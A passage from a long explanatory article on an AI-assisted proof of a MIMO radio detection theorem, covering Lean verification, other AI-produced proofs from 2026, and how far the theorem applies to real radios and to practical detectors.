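Papailiopoulos could not meet West's condition. He does not know Lean, according to 量子位, so he could not have judged whether a translation of his theorem was accurate. Translations can contain errors, and Lean cannot detect when a translated theorem differs from the one its author intended.

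The MIMO theorem shows how easily this could happen. Its condition on the SNR, ρ ≥ 2 log N, changes with N. A translator might write:

*Let ρ be a number with ρ ≥ 2 log N for every N. Then the detector's failure probability tends to zero as N grows.*

This statement closely resembles the theorem but applies to no radio link. Since log N grows without limit, no single number ρ is large enough for every N. A statement about all such numbers is automatically true because there are none, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that doesn't use bit flipping. A correct translation has to let ρ vary with N.

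The claim about running time would need similar care. The theorem states that the detector takes O(N³) operations on exact real numbers. A translator would have to define what counts as an operation and connect that definition to the algorithm, or leave this part out.

The concern is reasonable, but Lean was still an option. A person has to check only the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter than the 30-page argument. A colleague who knows Lean could have gone through them with Papailiopoulos.

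Lean would also have been good at catching errors that human checkers tend to miss. A formal version of the 2008 theorem would fix the word before introducing the random channel and noise, so Lean would reject a proof that applied the theorem to a word computed from them.

Lean could not, however, have replaced the days of simplification. If someone had formalised the unsimplified proof, Papailiopoulos would have had strong evidence that the theorem was true but still no way to explain why. He could also have simplified the proof first and then formalised it. The paper's footnote mentions only his own check.

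### Other AI proofs in 2026

Two months after the MIMO announcement, OpenAI released a much larger set of AI proofs. In *Open No More*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. People had chosen these problems too, but nobody had worked through each proof as Papailiopoulos did with the MIMO proof. One person spending a week on each of the 372 results would need more than seven years.

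Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. They found that 42% of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Papailiopoulos raised the same difficulty about his own theorem. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider a normal rate of repair for mathematics at this level.

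According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs in the release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders can learn more about how those ten were produced than about how the MIMO proof was.

Later in October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. As the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm takes time

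2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the input. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large n the algorithm beats 2^(cn), however small c is.

OpenAI's Lean proof proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the stronger one has not been formally verified.

Soon after the computer check, human experts Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of this proof that aimed for clarity rather than the best bounds. They had more freedom to simplify than Papailiopoulos did, because any exponent that grows more slowly than n refutes the hypothesis. The main MIMO result depends on the exact constant 2, so a simpler proof with a larger constant would not have established it. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the original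 proof.

An expert can also come to trust a proof well before understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes learning that an AI had solved one of his favourite problems from graduate school. It concerns games whose players share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. If the players cannot be certain of winning one copy of the game, the problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning many copies at once falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, but left open whether it falls exponentially.

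Yuen had always intended to return to the problem, and had tried GPT-5.5 on it about a month earlier without much progress. When a write-up of a proof arrived, Yuen was too busy to read it at first, but presumed it was correct and mentioned a reported Lean version. Papailiopoulos, by contrast, had the whole proof after GPT-5.6's repair but would not accept it until he could follow it.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He acknowledges that people could also leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. The MIMO proof is a small example of how a readable argument helps, since a reader can use its bounds to work out a much lower limit on the number of flips by hand.

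## What the theorem means for real radios

The theorem's model leaves out several features of working radios, and the written proof applies only to words far longer than any radio could send. The theorem therefore does not show that phones and base stations can now have maximum-likelihood accuracy with little computation, although the University of Wisconsin-Madison press summary links the result to the MIMO systems in modern mobile networks. The detector itself is practical, and simulations of similar detectors suggest that it would work well with a few hundred bits.

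### More antennas than streams

The theorem concerns a square channel, with as many received values as bits. Channels with large antenna arrays are often far from square, because the array usually receives far fewer separate signals, or streams, at once than it has antennas. Grimaldi, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Probabilistic Computing for Extremely Large-Scale MIMO Detection*, put 5G arrays at 64 to 128 antennas and expect 256 or more in 6G. Vijayan describes eight streams on an array of more than 32 antennas as a primary goal for coming networks.

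Spare antennas make detection easier because the columns of the channel matrix become more nearly perpendicular. LMMSE then removes most of the interference by itself, which leaves little for a better detector to gain. The large-system formula for LMMSE shows how little. Suppose each bit needs an SNR of 13.8 after detection. Compared with a receiver that faces no interference at all, LMMSE needs this much extra signal power:

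| Receiving antennas per stream | Extra power LMMSE needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 dB |
| 2 | 2.7 dB |
| 4 | 1.2 dB |
| 8 | 0.5 dB |

These figures assume a large channel with independent entries. The theorem covers the first row, where a better detector can save the most. With eight antennas per stream, even a perfect detector would save only about half a decibel.

Some real systems are square. Vijayan's example is a base station operating below 3 GHz, with four receiving antennas serving four users at once. If each user sends two bits at a time, using a set of four signals called 4-QAM, N is only 8.

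Radio signals also have two components, which engineers write as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. Converting a channel with n antennas at each end to real numbers gives a 2n×2n table in which every value appears twice. The theorem requires independent entries, so it does not strictly cover even an ideal complex channel with 4-QAM. If each antenna sends only one bit, the receiver gets 2n real values for n bits, an easier problem than the theorem's.

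### Correlated channels

In a real channel, nearby antennas often receive similar signals, so some columns of H point in similar directions. This can trap a bit-flipping search.

If two columns have equal squared length N, their correlation c is their dot product divided by N. When the transmitter sends opposite signs through them, without noise, getting one bit wrong raises the cost by 4ρ. Getting both wrong raises it by 8ρ(1 − c), because the two errors partly cancel. If c is above ½, the double error has a lower cost than either single error, so a search at the double error cannot improve the word by correcting just one of the two bits.

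ML detection can still succeed on such a channel. At c = 0.6 and ρ = 13.8, noise makes the double error fit better than the transmitted word in only about 1 in 2,000 transmissions. At c = 0.99, this happens about 30% of the time, so ML detection is unreliable too.

Independent Gaussian columns are often this similar in a small system but rarely in a large one. In a random 8×8 table, about one pair of columns in six (roughly five of the 28) has a correlation above ½ or below −½. In a 64×64 table, about one pair in 45,000 does, and most tables have no such pair. This may partly explain why Mohammed and colleagues found their search suboptimal with few antennas.

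Vijayan describes an extreme case called a keyhole channel. In a street canyon, waves from several users can reach the base station through one narrow opening, so their columns are nearly identical even though the users are far apart. The proof does not cover such channels because its probability bounds rely on independent columns.

### Larger sets of signals

Modern systems often send more than one bit in each component of the signal. In 16-QAM, each component is −3, −1, +1 or +3, so the average power is five times that of ±1 signals with the same spacing. Counting nearest neighbours therefore suggests a first-order threshold of 10 log N for N such components, compared with 2 log N for ±1 signals. The same count gives 42 log N for 64-QAM. These larger thresholds are predictions, because Papailiopoulos's theorem covers only ±1 signals.

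A local search also needs suitable moves, and flipping one sign at a time may not be enough for 16-QAM. Suppose each 16-QAM component is written as 2s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are each ±1. The value −1 is then (−1, +1) and the adjacent value +1 is (+1, −1), so moving between them takes two flips. A single flip from −1 leads to −3 or +3, and the move to +3 may increase the objective too much for the search to accept it.

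Mohammed and colleagues' search avoids this by changing a whole component at once. Their simulations showed the same trend with 16-QAM as with 4-QAM, and they conjectured that the method also approaches maximum-likelihood performance for larger signal sets.

Grimaldi and colleagues tested both representations with a random search that updates either single signs or whole symbols. Updating signs worked well with 4-QAM but deteriorated quickly with larger sets. Updating whole symbols gave better results:

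| Signal set | Result of the whole-symbol search |
|---|---|
| 16-QAM | Fewer bit errors than LMMSE in every test, from 8×8 to 256×256 antennas |
| 64-QAM | Needed longer runs to beat LMMSE at 64×64, and matched it at 256×256 |
| 256-QAM | Clearly better at 16×16 and 32×32; at 256×256, needed up to 10,000 iterations to match LMMSE |

The last result is a warning against assuming that local search has the same advantage with every signal set.

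### A channel the receiver has to estimate

Real receivers have only an estimate of H, and the channel can change before they use that estimate. Vijayan notes that linear detectors are especially sensitive to outdated estimates when there are as many users as antennas.

For ±1 signals, a simple calculation extends the theorem to a noisy estimate. Suppose the error in each entry of H is Gaussian with variance ε and independent of the estimate. For any transmitted word, these errors act as extra noise with power ρε at each receiving antenna. The estimated entries have variance 1 − ε, so the receiver faces the original problem with an effective SNR of

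ρ(1 − ε) / (1 + ρε)

If the detector uses this value and rescales the data accordingly, it recovers every bit in the limit whenever the effective SNR is at least 2 log N. This extension follows directly from the theorem, though the paper does not state it.

With an estimation error of ε, raising the transmitter's power cannot lift the effective SNR above (1 − ε)/ε. Reaching 13.8, the first-order threshold for 1,000 bits, therefore requires ε below 6.8%. For a million bits, ε must be below 3.5%. At any fixed estimation error, exact recovery becomes impossible once N is large enough.

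Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Deep MIMO Detection*, study neural networks for handling inaccurate channel estimates and nonlinear distortion. They start from DeepSIC, which repeatedly estimates each user's symbol while accounting for tentative estimates of the others. They propose GNNSIC, which uses the same network parameters for every user and every round. In their simulations, it matched or beat DeepSIC's symbol error rate with far fewer parameters and training samples. They also prove a bound on how well each detector generalises from its training data. DeepSIC's bound worsens exponentially with the number of rounds, and sharing parameters removes this exponential dependence.

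### Error-correcting codes

Most practical links use an error-correcting code, so the detector does not need to get every bit right. Under the standard capacity formula for a large square channel, a link with ideal codes and flexible signals can carry one bit per antenna at a constant SNR of about 4.8, whereas the uncoded threshold is already 13.8 for 1,000 bits.

A decoder works best when the detector also outputs how reliable each bit is, usually as the logarithm of the odds between +1 and −1. Papailiopoulos's detector returns only signs. Before it stops, however, it computes how much flipping each bit would increase the objective function, and half of that increase is a rough estimate of the log-odds.

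The estimate can be too confident because it uses only words that differ by one bit. In the first transmission of the two-antenna example, the correct word (+1, −1) has a cost of 0.13. Flipping the first bit raises the cost to 5.45, and flipping the second raises it to 4.81, which gives odds of about 14 to 1 for the first bit and 10 to 1 for the second. But the word (−1, +1), which differs in both bits, has a cost of only 3.17. Comparing the lowest-cost words for the two values of each bit gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 for both bits.

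The short list in Vijayan's reduced search may likewise omit the closest competing word. The proposed remedy is to lower the log-odds of a bit when its best competitor ranks far down the list. Vijayan expects common codes to tolerate moderately overconfident log-odds. The theorem does not cover soft outputs, or the detector's hard decisions at the constant SNRs where coded links operate.

### Exact arithmetic

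The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas hardware rounds its results. This is probably the least serious difference. The term N/ρ in the LMMSE equations keeps the largest eigenvalue of their matrix at most about 4ρ + 1 times the smallest. At ρ = 13.8 this bound is about 56, so solving the equations should lose fewer than two decimal digits of accuracy to rounding. Papailiopoulos makes no claim about finite precision, and a low-precision chip would still need testing.

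### How large N has to be

The proof often uses inequalities that hold only "for all sufficiently large N", and the paper does not work out how large that is. Its constants imply the following minimum sizes, which are separate calculations and do not appear in the paper:

| What has to hold | Requirement | Size of N |
|---|---|---|
| The ball of nearby words is smaller than the whole space | log N above 256 | above 10^111 |
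| The noise bound in the outer region | log N above about 4,160 | about 1,800 digits |
| The noise bound in the inner region | log N above about 28,400 | over 12,000 digits |
| The length bound in the inner region | log N above about 77,400 | over 33,000 digits |
| The length bound in the outer region | log N above about 2.7 × 10^14 | over 100 trillion digits |

The first requirement comes from the ball's radius, 4N/(log N)^(1/4). This is less than N only when (log N)^(1/4) exceeds 4, so N must be greater than about 10^111, which is already far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For smaller N, the ball contains every word, and the proof has no smaller region to search.

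The inner noise bound requires e^(9/(log N)^(1/4)) to be at most 2, so log N must be at least about 28,400. The outer length bound is much more demanding. It limits the failure probability for each error set to 2e^(−N/128), so the logarithm of the number of sets must be below N/128. At the ball's edge, this requires fewer than about one bit in 1,000 to be wrong. The permitted share of wrong bits is 4/(log N)^(1/4), which falls to that level only when N is enormous.

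The proof as written gives no guarantee for any radio anyone could build. This is a limit of the proof, not evidence against the detector. Papailiopoulos chose several constants for convenience, and the bounds allow for much worse behaviour than one would expect. A proof with sharper bounds could probably cover much smaller systems.

### What simulations show

Papailiopoulos reports no simulations, so the best evidence at realistic sizes comes from similar detectors. The most similar one is the search by Mohammed and colleagues, which performs well in problems with hundreds of dimensions.

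Some of those dimensions can come from time slots instead of antennas. A transmitter can spread data over several slots with a space-time code, and the receiver can detect the whole block at once. Mohammed and colleagues describe a system with 16 antennas at each end whose blocks have 512 real dimensions. With 64-QAM and an error-correcting code, it carries 72 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Their earlier simulations of such systems came close to capacity, even with correlated antennas and an estimated channel. These results are encouraging because the simulations covered several conditions outside the theorem, although a channel built from time slots has more structure than Papailiopoulos's random matrix.

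Grimaldi and colleagues provide evidence at larger sizes by simulating machines built from probabilistic bits, or p-bits, which switch randomly between two states but are more likely to take the one that gives a lower value of the cost function. The method is a form of the MCMC detector in which the temperature falls during the run. They ran 64 copies of the search in parallel, each making 100 sweeps through all the bits.

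With one bit per antenna, these searches matched a sphere decoder at 32×32, the largest size tested with this exact method. They made fewer errors than LMMSE at sizes up to 2048×2048. With 4-QAM, which is closer to the theorem's square model, the p-bit search again matched the sphere decoder at 32×32 and far outperformed LMMSE up to 1024×1024, where it detects 2,048 bits at a time.

The main comparison used 86,016 bits at each size. At 2048×2048 with one bit per antenna, that is only 42 words over three random channels. Zero errors in that many bits puts the error rate below about 3.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Grimaldi and colleagues print 1.16 in 100,000, which does not match their formula. A larger test of 4,200 words, each 2,048 bits long, found no errors when the energy per bit relative to the noise was above 10 dB. If the words count as independent trials, this puts the failure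 rate per word below about 0.07%.

That test comes close to measuring exact recovery, but it uses a different detector and an easier channel, with twice as many real observations as bits. Simulating Papailiopoulos's detector directly would be easy and would show how its word-error rate compares with the expected number of better one-bit neighbours.

### Practical alternatives

Engineers already had accurate detectors for small systems. TU Berlin notes that commercial systems do not use full ML detection. A receiver can still come very close to ML accuracy without testing every word.

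Vijayan's method, which dates to a patent granted in 2011, tries every value for one stream and, for each one, chooses the other symbols one at a time. It repeats this with each stream going first and keeps the best complete word. It tests 256 candidates instead of about 16.8 million for four streams of 64-QAM, and 32 instead of 65,536 for eight streams of 4-QAM.

In simulations on independent random channels, Vijayan found no visible loss relative to ML detection up to 4×4, and a loss below 0.1 to 0.2 dB at 6×6 and 8×8. The number of steps is fixed in advance, which suits hardware with strict deadlines. Because phones have only a few antennas, a short list of this kind is a more natural choice for them than a method justified in the limit of infinitely many bits.

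Learned detectors are another option, though they usually take longer than LMMSE. Wizwand's *MIMO Detection on Rayleigh Fading MIMO 8x8*, a benchmark table with results from September 2025, lists 0.0068 seconds per 1,000 samples for LMMSE, 0.03 to 0.09 seconds for several neural detectors and 2.1 seconds for full ML detection. The comparison is rough because these times depend on hardware and software.

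Grimaldi and colleagues present p-bit machines as a low-complexity method for very large arrays because each sweep takes order N² operations. But running 64 copies for 100 sweeps each takes about 6,400N² operations, which is more than N³ until N exceeds 6,400. The machine also needs the products of the channel's columns, which take order N³ operations to compute for each new channel. Its advantage therefore depends on running many operations in parallel. Grimaldi and colleagues cite a programmable chip that took 0.47 milliseconds for 100 sweeps on a 64×64 problem with one bit per antenna, and they expect specialised chips to handle much larger arrays in under a millisecond.

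### What engineers gain

Grimaldi and colleagues describe linear detectors such as LMMSE as the industry standard, so many receivers already perform the first of Papailiopoulos's two steps. The second step, bit flipping, needs little extra computation. An engineer with a large, nearly square system could add it to an existing receiver without new hardware or a trained network, and measure the improvement.

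The theorem also explains why this familiar method can work so well. On a large random channel, a reasonably good first guess puts the search in a region with no false local minima. When the method fails, the first guess may have too many errors, or some columns of the channel matrix may be too similar. For correlated columns, a natural remedy is to let the search flip selected pairs of bits, so that it can correct a double error in one move.

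The result gives detector designers a benchmark. No new method for the square Gaussian channel can improve on the first-order threshold of 2 log N, however much computation it uses. A new method can still be faster, work better at small N, produce reliable soft outputs or cope with correlated channels. The theorem leaves these improvements open, and they matter more to a working radio than the last improvement in an uncoded limit.
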